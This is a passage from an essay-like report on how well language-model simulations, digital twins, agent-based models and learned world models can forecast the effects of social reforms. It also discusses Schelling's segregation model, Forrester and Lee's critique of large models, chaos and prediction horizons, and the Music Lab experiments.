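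GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large the effects would be. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, explains in a commentary that it overestimated them by a factor of about two in the *Nature* study. A correlation doesn't reveal this error. Predictions of 2, 4 and 6, for example, correlate perfectly with real effects of 1, 2 and 3. The exaggeration does no harm if a government only wants to pick the best of several messages, but it matters once a reform costs money. Suppose a scheme costs $300 per person and the simulator predicts a benefit of $400. If the true benefit is $200, the scheme loses $100 on everyone who takes part.

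Halving every prediction would correct the exaggeration if it were always twofold, but establishing that takes real experiments, and the factor may differ for other kinds of intervention. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article about the study in the German newspaper taz, reports that people who forecast experimental results exaggerate in the same way.

The predictions were also less accurate for 606 effects from a second collection of 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions side by side. Expert forecasters did about as badly, so the lower accuracy may be due more to the interventions than to the language model. In the American surveys, GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants than for others. Combining its forecasts with human ones gave better results than either alone, which suggests that people and the model make partly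 different mistakes.

Training models on past experiments may improve such simulations. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments for *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. They report that fine-tuning on these answers made simulations more accurate across several fields.

### Forecasting without simulated people

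A model can also forecast an effect directly, as an economist might after reading a research plan. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the descriptions that researchers register before they run a trial. The models had no web access and predicted results that came out after their training data ended. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, all first released in 2026.

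Trials measure outcomes in different units, so Vivalt converted every effect into standard deviations, a measure of how much an outcome varies from person to person. If earnings in a group have a standard deviation of $20,000, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is $2,000.

The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Always predicting the average effect in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082.

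Those errors are small partly because the effects are small, so a forecaster who always predicted zero would often be close too. Vivalt provides figures for a stricter comparison, using 538 questions where the trials' own chance error could be removed. The typical effect on those questions (the root mean square) was about 0.20 standard deviations, and Astra's typical error was about 0.12. Astra did far better than predicting zero every time, but its typical error was still 60% of the typical effect. A few papers accounted for many of the largest errors, so a planner could expect most forecasts to be close and a few to be far off.

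Peng and colleagues' digital twins missed people's average answers by about 0.35 standard deviations, more than the typical effect in Vivalt's trials. Such twins could detect an effect that small only if most of their error was the same with and without the treatment, so that it cancelled out when the two results were compared.

The newer models exaggerated much less than GPT-4 did in the *Nature* study. For the three newest, each additional unit of predicted effect corresponded to 0.86 to 0.90 units of reported effect, whereas twofold exaggeration would give about 0.5. The two studies used different methods and kinds of trial, so better models may be only part of the reason.

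Vivalt also tested calibration, which is whether a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Each model gave a range that was supposed to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. For GPT-5.1, the oldest, the figure was 65%. Errors were generally larger when the ranges were wider, so the width of a range gave some indication of how hard the question was. A government could use these widths to decide which reforms most need a real trial.

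The sample probably over-represents studies that are easy to forecast, because Vivalt chose trials with detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be better for trials with longer plans. Only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions drawn from those plans remained after later steps, such as matching each question to a published result.

In this method, the model predicts a number directly from a description of a trial, without simulating a society, so its success is not evidence that simulated people behave like real ones. If anything, it raises the question of what simulated people add. One answer is that a critic can inspect their reactions, whereas a bad direct forecast is hard to trace to a particular mistake.

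### Replacing the control group

*Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to estimate only one of the two outcomes needed to calculate the effect of job-training programmes. Tax records show what participants earned after the training. The model estimates what they would have earned without it, which nobody can observe. A randomised trial estimates this from a control group of people who wanted to join but were randomly denied a place.

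Chetty and colleagues used tax records covering 327 million American adults between 1999 and 2025 in place of a control group. They trained a machine-learning model to predict later earnings from work history, age, sex, family and neighbourhood, using the records of people who had not enrolled in the programme. They then applied it to the participants. Each resulting "digital twin" is a statistical prediction of what one participant would have earned without the programme. It does not simulate a personality or answer questions.

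The estimated effects had a correlation of 0.93 with the results of 37 randomised trials. The typical error was $2,073 a year, slightly less than the $2,126 for the trials, whose smaller groups leave more room for chance. Since the measured effects ranged from a loss of $1,188 to a gain of $27,303, estimates this accurate can distinguish good programmes from poor ones. The older statistical methods that Chetty and colleagues tried, with less data about each person, had about two and a half times as much bias. (Chetty leads an organisation that uses the new method to invest in training programmes.)

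The method can also measure effects in places and years that no trial has covered, and those effects varied widely. The programme Year Up United raised annual earnings by an estimated $5,198 for people who enrolled in 2007 and by $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017. In one city the gain grew from $3,781 in 2007 to $13,247 in 2022, while in another it stayed at around $6,783. The curriculum was largely the same everywhere, but sites differed greatly in how many trainees they placed in full-time jobs in the industry they had trained for. Such variation within a single programme makes it harder to derive a national plan from a list of known treatment effects.

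Chetty and colleagues can observe life with the programme and have to predict life without it, for which they have records of millions of people living without it. A utopian planner also has to predict the missing half of the comparison, but that half is life under a new design, which nobody has experienced. Better records of the existing society would improve the planner's knowledge of life without the design, which is already the easier half.

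### From single reforms to a whole society

If future models could predict the result of every trial of these kinds without error, governments could discard bad reforms without trying them on anyone. Even today's models are useful for this. Luke Hewitt told Miller that he would simulate an experiment on climate attitudes or trust in vaccines before running it with people. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when adding model predictions to data from real participants makes an experiment more precise. All of this would make piecemeal social engineering faster and safer, but it would not show that anyone can predict the results of utopian social engineering.

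The changes in these studies were small compared with creating a new society. Some participants read a message, which takes minutes. Job training takes longer, and Chetty and colleagues tracked some participants' earnings for more than a decade, but those participants still looked for work in the ordinary American labour market. Vivalt's sample includes school phone bans and restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. These are real public policies, but each changes one rule in an existing school or benefit system. None of the studies changed who owns property, how courts work and how people choose a government all at once.

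A simulator's errors are also more likely to cancel when the change is small. In a survey experiment, the two groups live in the same country and differ only in whether they read a few paragraphs. If a model overestimates how much Americans trust scientists, it will probably do so for both groups, and much of the error will cancel. When a planner compares the present society with one that has no private property, there is much less reason to expect the same errors on both sides. A model may therefore be less reliable for large changes than its record on small ones suggests. People may also abandon the habits a model has learned when the rules change, a problem economists call the Lucas critique.

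A defender of simulation could reply that a model can predict each part of a large design separately. This can work well if the parts' effects simply add up and the model's errors are independent, because some of the errors then cancel. Suppose a design contains ten reforms, each of which would raise wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations on its own, and the model's typical error about each is 0.12, or 60% of the effect. Under those conditions, the total effect is 2 standard deviations and the typical error is 0.12 × √10, or 0.38, which is 19% of the total effect.

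Now suppose that the reforms interfere with one another slightly, so that each pair reduces the total by 0.05. The 45 pairs together take away 2.25, so the design now lowers wellbeing by 0.25, even though every reform in it works on its own. A trial would need about 50,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting just one of these interactions by the usual statistical standard. If society is nearly decomposable, as Barrett suggests, most of the interactions may be close to zero in the short run, and adding up the reforms' separate effects would then be reasonable. But a planner would need evidence that this is true of the particular reforms in the design.

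Language models have predicted interactions less well than single effects. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) replicated 156 psychological experiments with three models, including GPT-4. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. They also produced effects two to three times as large as those in the human studies. These models are old, but interactions within a psychology experiment are much simpler than those between a tax system and a school system.

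Good calibration would reduce the danger, because a well-calibrated model would give a very wide range for a design unlike anything in its training data, and the planner would know not to rely on it. But Vivalt measured calibration on ordinary trials, and a model that is well calibrated on those might still be overconfident about a new kind of society. Miller reports that Hewitt's test for trusting a model is whether the intended use is close enough to uses on which people have already validated it. The redesign of a whole society is too different from those uses to pass.

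Relying on simulation could also make the models harder to correct. The sociologist Josef Brüderl, quoted in taz, fears a degenerative process in which synthetic data produce findings that feed into the next generation of synthetic data. Real experiments showed that the effects GPT-4 predicted were twice as large as the real ones. If governments stopped running such experiments, a similar error in a later model could go unnoticed.

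Finally, the effect of a reform can depend on how many people it reaches. Chetty and colleagues assume that one person's earnings do not depend on who else receives training, which is a reasonable approximation when participants are a tiny share of the population. Suppose a city has 1,000 vacancies for computer technicians, and a programme trains 50 people, who all find jobs and earn $10,000 a year more than before. If the city trained 20,000 people instead and employers created no new jobs, only 1,000 of them could benefit, and the average gain would fall to $500. It would fall further if competition lowered technicians' wages, but it could be much higher if the supply of trained workers attracted new companies. A model that predicted the effect of the small programme perfectly could still be wrong about the large one, because that effect depends on how workers and employers respond to one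 another.

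## From simulated individuals to a simulated society

To predict what happens when a city trains 20,000 technicians for 1,000 vacancies, a model needs what modellers call an environment, which no interview transcript contains. The environment includes a network that determines who meets or hears from whom, institutions such as courts and tax offices that attach consequences to what people do, and markets in which one person's purchase can change the price the next person pays. It also includes physical limits, such as the number of seats on a bus, and rules for the order in which events happen and who finds out about them.

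### One time step of an agent-based model

In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) set out a general form for these simulators, with five stages in each time step. In a model of a local labour market where one step is a week, the stages would work like this:

1. The software decides what each agent can see. One jobseeker might see ten advertisements on a website, while another hears about a single opening from a cousin.
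2. A scheduler picks the agents who will act this week.
3. Each of those agents chooses an action, using either a language model or a written rule such as "apply for the best-paid job you are qualified for".
4. The agents' memories and beliefs change. Someone who has had three rejections may now settle for lower pay.
5. The environment changes. Employers fill posts, wages rise in trades that are short of workers, and the next week begins.

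In a simulated society, who sees what and who acts when can determine the result, even if the people and their circumstances are otherwise the same. Suppose 100 jobseekers face 100 identical vacancies. Each applies for one job, and each employer can hire only one applicant. If everybody applies for the job at the top of the same list, only one person finds work. If they all choose at random at the same time, about 63 do (100 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)), because some employers get several applications and others get none. If they apply one after another and can see which jobs have gone, all 100 find work.

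### How mild preferences can segregate a street

Interaction can also produce a pattern that nobody wanted, as in the economist Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, which is simple enough to run by hand with coins on a checkerboard. The mechanism is easiest to follow on a single street.

Suppose red and blue households alternate along a very long street. Each household cares about its four nearest neighbours, two on either side, and stays as long as at least two of them are its own colour. At first every household stays, because the neighbours two doors away on either side share its colour.

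Then one red household leaves for a new job, and a blue household moves in. The red household two doors along now has only one red neighbour out of four, so it moves away. For the same reason, no other red household will take the empty house, but a blue one will. The next red household then has only one red neighbour, so it leaves too. The change spreads in both directions until the whole street is blue, although every household that left would have been happy to stay on the mixed street. Something similar happens on Schelling's two-dimensional board. In a common computer version, households that need only 30% of their neighbours to be like them typically end up with about 70%.

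A survey of the street would not have revealed this. Every household would have said it was content to live among equal numbers of red and blue neighbours, and perfect digital twins of the households would have said the same. A planner who added up the answers would have expected the street to stay mixed. It would have done so if a red family had bought the first empty house, so a forecast for this street depends on who buys that one house.

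Schelling's model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, but not that they caused it in any particular city. Discriminatory lending and restrictive property contracts also segregated American cities. A simulation can therefore reproduce a pattern through the wrong cause and mislead anyone who uses it to choose a remedy.

### Predicting a society without simulating its people

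The alternative to an agent-based model is a learned world model. In *Policy4OOD*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one on the American opioid crisis.

The model uses monthly figures for 48 US states from 2019 to 2024, including overdose deaths, unemployment, age structure and drug offences, and treats state laws as the actions. A language model breaks the text of each law into short statements (for example, that a monitoring programme restricts opioid prescriptions), which the system turns into numbers. The system combines each state's figures with those of its neighbours, because drugs and patients cross borders. It then uses six months of history to predict deaths over the following six months.

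Ma and colleagues trained the model on the earlier years and tested it on deaths in 2023 and 2024. Its average error was about 5% lower than the best of nine other forecasting methods. When they removed all the information about laws, the error rose by about 8%, so that information improved the forecasts modestly.

These tests covered only what happened under laws that states had passed. Ma and colleagues also used the model to estimate what would have happened otherwise. It predicted about 62 more deaths over six months if Tennessee had not passed a law regulating addiction treatment providers and recovery homes. It also predicted many more deaths if the state had introduced the law six months earlier. Ma and colleagues suggest this may be because early enforcement would have pushed people towards substitutes. Both predictions could be right, but the model does not separate the effect of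 a law from other things happening in the states that passed similar ones.

Ma and colleagues say that nobody can check these estimates against reality and that they cannot replace proper causal estimates. They base the model's credibility on its accuracy in ordinary forecasting. That may not be enough, because realistic answers did not lead to accurate effects in Li and Ji's climate experiments.

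### Forrester, The Limits to Growth and Lee's requiem

Models of whole societies are older than machine learning. In *Urban Dynamics* (1969), Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a city using stocks, such as houses, businesses and workers, and flows that raise or lower them, such as construction and migration. The computer repeatedly applied equations of the form

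stock next year = stock this year + inflow − outflow,

in which each flow depended on the other stocks. If there were more jobs than workers, for example, more people moved in.

Forrester ran the model over 250 simulated years and concluded that building cheap housing for the poor made a city worse off. The housing took land that businesses could have used, and it attracted more people than there were jobs for. He recommended demolishing slum housing and encouraging industry instead. But Forrester had estimated few of the model's relationships from data. The model also treated the city as a fixed area of land in an unchanging outside world, so it could not show what happened to the people who left.

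*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues, applied the same method to the whole world. Their model linked population, food, industry, non-renewable resources and pollution. In the standard run, growth ended in collapse during the twenty-first century as resources ran short. When they doubled the initial resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. Critics at the University of Sussex replied in 1973 that the assumptions had produced this result. They let technology for finding resources and controlling pollution improve by a percent or two every year, and this postponed the collapse indefinitely. The two sides disagreed about how fast technology would improve, which more computing power could not have settled.

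Also in 1973, the planning scholar Douglass Lee published "Requiem for Large-Scale Models", a critique of the large land-use and transport models that American planners had built during the 1960s. Few of these models had been much use, and Lee identified seven flaws in them, which he called sins.

| Lee's charge | What was wrong | Have data and computing power answered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hypercomprehensiveness | One model tried to copy a whole city and serve too many purposes | No, and ambitions have grown |
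| Grossness | The results were too coarse for actual decisions | Largely |
| Hungriness | The models needed more data than planners had | Partly |
| Wrongheadedness | The equations did not behave as their builders believed | No |
| Complicatedness | There were too many interacting parts for anyone to follow, and errors multiplied | No |
| Mechanicalness | Rounding and step-by-step calculation distorted the results | Rounding yes, the order of steps no |
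| Expensiveness | The models cost more than they were worth | Largely, as far as computing goes |

Computing has become much cheaper. *S²-MAS* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) simulated 24 million household decisions in just under four hours on 14 graphics processors. Cheaper computing also lets models follow individual households and vehicles, where older models had only districts.

Data have improved unevenly. Chetty and colleagues had national tax records, but Policy4OOD had only six years of monthly figures, and no dataset records what every citizen believes or whom they trust. Faster computers still produce wrong results if the equations are wrong. Complicatedness has, if anything, become worse. The Sussex critics could read the equations behind *The Limits to Growth* and change the one they disputed, but nobody can do that with the billions of parameters in a language model.

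Lee advised starting with a particular policy problem and building the simplest model that would help with it. Popper gave similar advice about reform, but a simulator for a whole new society would require the opposite approach.

### Societies of language-model agents

Language models have nevertheless brought large simulations back. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most elaborate, a simulated city with more than 10,000 agents. Agents drive, walk or take the bus on real road maps, and each trip takes time and costs money. A simulated social media platform can filter messages and ban accounts. Firms pay wages, a government taxes them, banks pay interest and a statistics office calculates gross domestic product. Each agent had about 492 interactions in a typical day, but 466 were requests for information about the city and only nine were messages to other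 agents.

Piao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated economy lacks detailed markets for goods and labour. Agents receive wages, but the model has no unemployment or bargaining over pay, so it could not represent 20,000 technicians competing for 1,000 jobs.

In one experiment, the agents discussed gun control. With no intervention, 39% became more extreme and 33% more moderate. When agents received persuasive messages only from their own side, 52% became more extreme. When they received messages only from the other side, 89% became more moderate and the remaining 11% changed sides. The effect of hearing only one's own side is plausible, but not one agent resisted the opposing messages, which is suspicious because real people often do. In 2017 the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an account that shared opposing political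 views, and the Republicans became more conservative.

Another experiment used the real case of a woman found in chains in Xuzhou, which had caused outrage in China. Inflammatory messages about the case spread further among the agents than neutral ones, which agrees with earlier research on social networks. Suspending accounts that repeatedly shared inflammatory messages reduced the spread more than cutting the links between accounts did. That comparison could be useful to a platform, but Piao and colleagues did not test it against data from a real one.

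*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, by Shirani and Bayati (2025), has a much better standard of comparison, a Facebook experiment with 61 million users. Facebook showed some users a plain reminder to vote and others one that also showed friends who had already voted. Only the version with friends raised turnout. Shirani and Bayati gave each of 20,000 agents a demographic profile drawn from US census data and a place in a real Twitter network. In each round, the active agents read up to five posts, decided which to like or answer, reported how likely they were to vote and chose when to log in again.

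The simulation ranked the two messages correctly. When every agent saw the version with friends, turnout was 5.6 percentage points higher than when none did, compared with 1.2 points for the plain reminder. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment is famous and the language models' training data probably included accounts of it.

The simulation got the sizes of the effects badly wrong. The direct effect of the message with friends was 3.9 points in the simulation and 0.39 on Facebook. The simulation also underestimated how much the effect spreads from person to person. On Facebook, the messages directly produced about 60,000 extra votes, and their spread through the network produced another 280,000, or 82% of the total. In the simulation, the network's share was about 30%. A campaign that relied on the simulator would put too much effort into reaching people directly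 and too little into reaching people who influence their friends.

Shirani and Bayati suggest several reasons for the differences. The agents saw the message for up to 30 days, whereas Facebook users saw it on only one day. The agents also had no other distractions and never talked to one another face to face. These are all faults in the simulated environment, so more accurate copies of the voters would not remove them.

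In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) compared simulated behaviour with Google's records of people's movements in the United Arab Emirates during the COVID-19 pandemic. They gave ten personas the date and a score from 0 to 100 for how strict the government's restrictions were. Each persona returned probabilities of going to work, to the shops and so on. A formula fitted to a year of earlier data then converted the averaged probabilities into a predicted change in movement.

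On ten later dates, the twins' average error across six kinds of place was 25.8 points, compared with 32.5 for a standard machine-learning model. This advantage came entirely from workplaces, where the standard model's error was 70 points and the twins' was less than 8. Across the other five kinds of place, the standard model was more accurate, with an average error of 24.9 compared with 29.4 for the twins. Without the fitted formula, the twins' overall error was 78, so they depended heavily on the earlier data.

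Koaik and colleagues also tried different levels of restriction for one day in April 2020. The predicted share of people staying at home was 73% at a strictness of 60, 93% at the actual level of 90, and 95% at 100. They checked the predictions for 60 and 100 only by confirming that the share rose with strictness, levelled off and seemed reasonable. Each persona answered alone, so personas could not infect one another or copy their neighbours' behaviour.

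S²-MAS is by far the largest of these projects, but its households don't affect one another either. Its creators, most of them at the University of Hong Kong, constructed 500 million synthetic households and simulated 12 million of them. For each household, a small model trained on financial surveys selected one of three options for a large purchase, which were to postpone it, borrow half the price, or borrow all of it. Separate accounting software then tracked the household's cash and debts for a year.

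When the price of the purchase and the credit limit both rose from 20,000 to 30,000 yuan, average spending rose by 2,887 yuan and the share of households that defaulted on a loan rose by 1.7 percentage points. Across 12 million households, this is about 35 billion yuan of extra spending, but in the simulation it did not raise prices, lead shops to hire or make banks tighten their lending. Li, Wang and colleagues did not compare these results with real purchases. All 2.4 million households headed by someone aged 65 or over postponed the purchase in both cases, and the team recommends checking this against what older people actually buy.

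The team did test the decision models on real people. On survey questions about household finances, the small model chose the right answer 74.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for always guessing the most common answer. A harder test involved 1,060 Chinese households around the time of an income tax cut in 2018. The team's most accurate model missed a household's annual spending by 51,312 yuan on average. Assuming that each household would spend the same as before the tax cut gave an average error of 52,421 yuan, only about 2% worse.

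The same model predicted that the tax cut, worth about 221 yuan per household over three months, would make households spend 904 yuan less. The true effect is uncertain because nobody knows what these households would have spent without the tax cut, but a fall four times as large as the gain in income is hard to believe. Again, the model that best predicted how much people spend did poorly at predicting how their spending would change.

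The results also depended on the language of the prompt. A smaller set of tests on the same kind of purchase used the same model, households and finances with prompts in English and Chinese. Raising the price and credit limit increased predicted spending by 17,148 yuan with the English prompts and by 1,194 yuan with the Chinese ones.

### Why better agents would not be enough

Li and Tao argue that simulators like these would remain unreliable even if the agents behaved much more like people. Much of what people do depends on what they are allowed to do, what they are rewarded for and what comes to their attention, so the same population can behave very differently under another voting rule, pricing system or recommendation algorithm.

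This matters most when someone uses a simulation to test a policy. Suppose a government plans to audit more tax returns. In reality, the policy works because audits catch more people who cheat and others hear about it. If the simulation has no tax office, its builder can only add a sentence to each agent's prompt saying that audits are now more common. The result would measure how a language model responds to that sentence.

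Every agent also learns about the policy at once, through its prompt. Li and Tao point out that information can exist without people being aware of it. If the policy is a new benefit, the simulation will overstate how many people claim it, because in real life many who are entitled to it never hear of it.

Li and Tao's case is conceptual and they report no experiment, but a classic result in economics supports it. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated an auction in which the traders were programs that made random bids and offers, limited only by a rule against trading at a loss. The market still achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade. Since the traders had no intelligence, the rules of the auction must have produced most of that efficiency.

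Other researchers think the main obstacle is still the accuracy of the individual agents, and that realistic collective behaviour will follow once the agents are accurate enough. This view has some merit, because institutions consist partly of people, and a good enough copy of a tax inspector might behave like one. But the simulation's designers would still have to give the copy tax returns to inspect, a limit on how many it could check in a week and the power to impose a fine.

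A different objection is that writing down all the rules of the environment brings back the rigid assumptions that language models were supposed to replace. If the rules determine the outcome, the agents only supply a narrative for it. Li and Tao acknowledge this tension but reply that leaving the rules out just moves the assumptions into prompts and software, where they are harder to notice. In the voting simulation, for example, the prompts told agents that they were more likely to engage with posts that people they followed had engaged with, so some of the peer influence in the results came from Shirani and Bayati's instructions.

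Li and Tao recommend making the environment explicit so that others can inspect it, then changing one part at a time to see whether the conclusion holds. A planner comparing two designs could run both several times, varying the order in which agents act and how quickly news reaches them. If the same design won every time, the planner would have some reason to trust the ranking. Otherwise, the ranking would depend on choices that the modeller might have made for convenience.

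A planner of a new society has an advantage here because the institutions are part of the design and their rules are already written down. But Popper's point about the people who staff institutions still applies, so the written rules are only part of the environment that citizens will face. The simulation also has to start with particular people who know one another and have heard particular things. Such details can affect the result for everybody, as changing the buyer of one house did on Schelling's street.

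## Chaotic dynamics and how far ahead a society can be predicted

The forecast for Schelling's street depended on who bought one house, which a careful planner could find out. Chaotic systems are harder to predict because tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so a detail too small to measure can eventually change the whole outcome. A simulator with the right people, institutions and rules could still produce a wrong forecast because its starting state was slightly off.

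### How quickly errors grow

Suppose two copies of a system follow exactly the same rules but start a tiny distance *δ*₀ apart. If the system is chaotic, the distance between them after time *t* is roughly

*δ*(*t*) = *δ*₀ × exp(*λt*),

where exp(*λt*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *λt*. The Lyapunov exponent, *λ*, is the average rate at which small differences grow. It is positive in a chaotic system. If it is negative, small differences die away.

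A forecast is useful until its error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate, *Δ*. Setting *δ*(*T*) equal to *Δ* and dividing by *δ*₀ gives *Δ*/*δ*₀ = exp(*λT*). Taking logarithms then gives the prediction horizon:

*T* = (1/*λ*) × ln(*Δ*/*δ*₀).

*Predictability*, by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, points out that this time, *T*, depends only weakly on the initial error. If a better instrument makes *δ*₀ ten times smaller, *T* rises by ln(10)/*λ*, or about 2.3/*λ*. The next tenfold improvement adds the same amount again, no matter how much harder it is to achieve.

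For example, suppose that errors in a forecast of the unemployment rate double every three months, and that a government can tolerate an error of 1.6 percentage points.

| Error in the starting figure (percentage points) | How long the forecast stays good enough |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 months |
| 0.01 | 22 months |
| 0.001 | 32 months |
| 0.000001 (one person in a workforce of 100 million) | 62 months |

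Even with a count off by one worker, the forecast would hold for only about five years. A 20-year forecast would require a starting error no larger than about a trillionth of a trillionth of a percentage point.

Scientists took a long time to accept this limit. In 1986 the mathematician James Lighthill apologised for misleading the educated public about the determinism of systems that obey Newton's laws, as *How Far Can We Trust Chaos* (2025) recounts.

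### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, works through an example with undisputed rules. A player wants to know where a ball will go as it bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm and is at least *L* = 5 cm from the others.

If the player's estimate of the ball's path is off by a small distance *d*, the ball hits the disk at a slightly different point than predicted, where the surface is at a slightly different angle. The angles differ by at least *d*/*R*, and the bounce doubles that difference. After the ball travels a distance *L* to the next disk, the real and predicted paths are at least 2*L*/*R* × *d* apart. With these measurements, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

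An initial error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. An initial error a thousand times larger would reach that size after about eight bounces, so measuring a thousand times more precisely lets the player predict only about four more bounces.

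Heninger argues that quantum mechanics rules out measurements finer than an atom. This limit seems too strict for an object as heavy as a pinball, but that hardly affects the conclusion, because knowing the starting position ten million times more precisely would extend the prediction by only ten bounces.

### Why one exponent is not enough

In many systems, an error's growth rate depends on its size, whereas the simple formula assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. *Predictability in the large* reports that in simulations of turbulent fluids, an error of size *δ* grows at a rate proportional to 1/*δ*², so small errors grow much faster than large ones. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* calculates the horizon in such systems by adding up the time the error spends at each size, which here gives a total proportional to *Δ*² − *δ*₀². If the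 starting error *δ*₀ is one-tenth of the tolerated error *Δ*, the forecast already reaches 99% of its maximum length, so better measurement can add only the last 1%.

The same calculation suggests that rough forecasts can stay useful for longer, because large errors grow slowly. This may also be true of societies. What people are talking about can change in hours, while the age structure of a population changes over decades, so a planner may be able to forecast the number of pensioners much further ahead than the topics in the news. However, nobody has measured how errors of different sizes grow in a whole society.

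Chaos matters to a planner only if errors grow quickly compared with the length of the plan. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), chaos in networks of neurons typically makes errors grow substantially in less than a second. The churning of rock inside the Earth may also be chaotic, but errors there probably take at least 100,000 years to grow substantially, which is too slow to affect any government's plans.

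A society simulator would also introduce errors of its own, because its rule for how a society changes would be approximate. Even with a perfect starting state, it would add a small error in every simulated period, and chaos would amplify each one.

### What survives chaos

Weather forecasts become useless after about ten days, yet anyone can predict that next July in London will be warmer than next January. Forecasters cannot predict the sequence of sunny and rainy days that far ahead, but they can still predict the averages, the usual range and the probability of extremes.

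A one-line model shows how this is possible. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Biologists use versions of this rule to model an animal population that grows when it is small and shrinks when it is crowded. Errors double at each step on average, so an initial error of one millionth becomes as large as the whole range in about 20 steps. But the long-run figures can be predicted without measuring the starting value precisely, because from almost any starting point *x* averages 0.5 and is below 0.25 a third of the time.

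With a complicated simulator, planners can estimate such figures by running an ensemble, which is many runs with slightly different starting states and chance events. If unemployment stays between 4% and 7% in 950 runs out of 1,000, they can plan for that range without knowing which run resembles the future. The ensemble includes only possibilities that the simulator allows. For example, if the simulated army never intervenes in politics, the runs will contain no coups.

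Ensembles are also necessary for measuring a reform's effect, even with a perfect simulator. In a chaotic society, renaming a government office might eventually lead to a different history, so the difference between one run with the reform and one run without it would include many accidental differences as well as the reform's effect.

Suppose a society's score varies between simulation runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a reform raises it by 1 point on average. With 200 runs of each version, the estimated effect would have a standard error of 1 point, as large as the effect itself. With 20,000 runs of each, the standard error would be 0.1 points. Computers can do that many runs, but the citizens will live through only one history. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen run with the reform would score higher than one without it only about 53% of the time. A small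 average gain is therefore a weak reason to adopt an irreversible design, especially if some of its runs end in disaster.

### When averages are stable

Large numbers make some social averages very steady. Suppose each of a million workers has a 5% chance of losing their job this year. If the risks are independent, about 50,000 will lose their jobs, typically give or take only about 220. An insurer can plan for that total without knowing which workers it will include.

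Lifespans show the same contrast between groups and individuals. N-IUSSP's *Can we really predict individual-level longevity* reports that average lifespans differ by roughly three years between social groups, while ages at death within each group spread over more than 25 years. A pension fund can use the averages, but they are little help in predicting when a particular member will die.

The steadiness depends on people's outcomes being independent. If the job losses of any two workers have a correlation of just 0.01, perhaps because the workers depend on the same banks, the typical deviation rises from about 220 people to about 21,800. Adding more workers would hardly help, because the shared risk does not average out.

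Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that a chaotic system may be multistable, settling into quite different patterns depending on how it starts. Schelling's street has more than one stable pattern. If a street is equally likely to become all red or all blue, it is half red on average, even though it never settles into that mix. Heninger and Johnson add that a chaotic system may also be non-stationary, so that even its averages drift unpredictably.

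National politics can depend on accidents in a similar way. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful and failed attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, since luck often determines which attempts succeed. When the leader was an autocrat, a successful assassination made a lasting move towards democracy more likely. An ensemble could still give useful odds for such a country, but it couldn't show which future its citizens would get.

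### Eight histories of one music market

Researchers can rerun the history of a small market, though not that of a country. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment on a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download those they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, all starting at zero.

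A song's popularity varied between worlds. The songs most popular with people who could not see the counts rarely did badly, and the least popular rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", which ranked 26th among people choosing independently but came first in one world and 40th in another.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first version, they showed the songs in a grid, in random order. In the second, people who could see the download counts got a list with the most popular song at the top. This stronger signal made success more unequal and also harder to predict. But in both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. A planner could have predicted that showing the counts would create bigger hits, but not which songs they would be.

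That may be enough for a planner designing a music website, but not when the competitors are political parties or religions, because a society's character depends on which of them wins.

*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment on how long the effects of a single disturbance last. The researchers showed 12,207 participants false download counts that made the least popular songs look the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered their popularity. One disturbance can therefore have lasting effects on some outcomes and only temporary effects on others in the same system.

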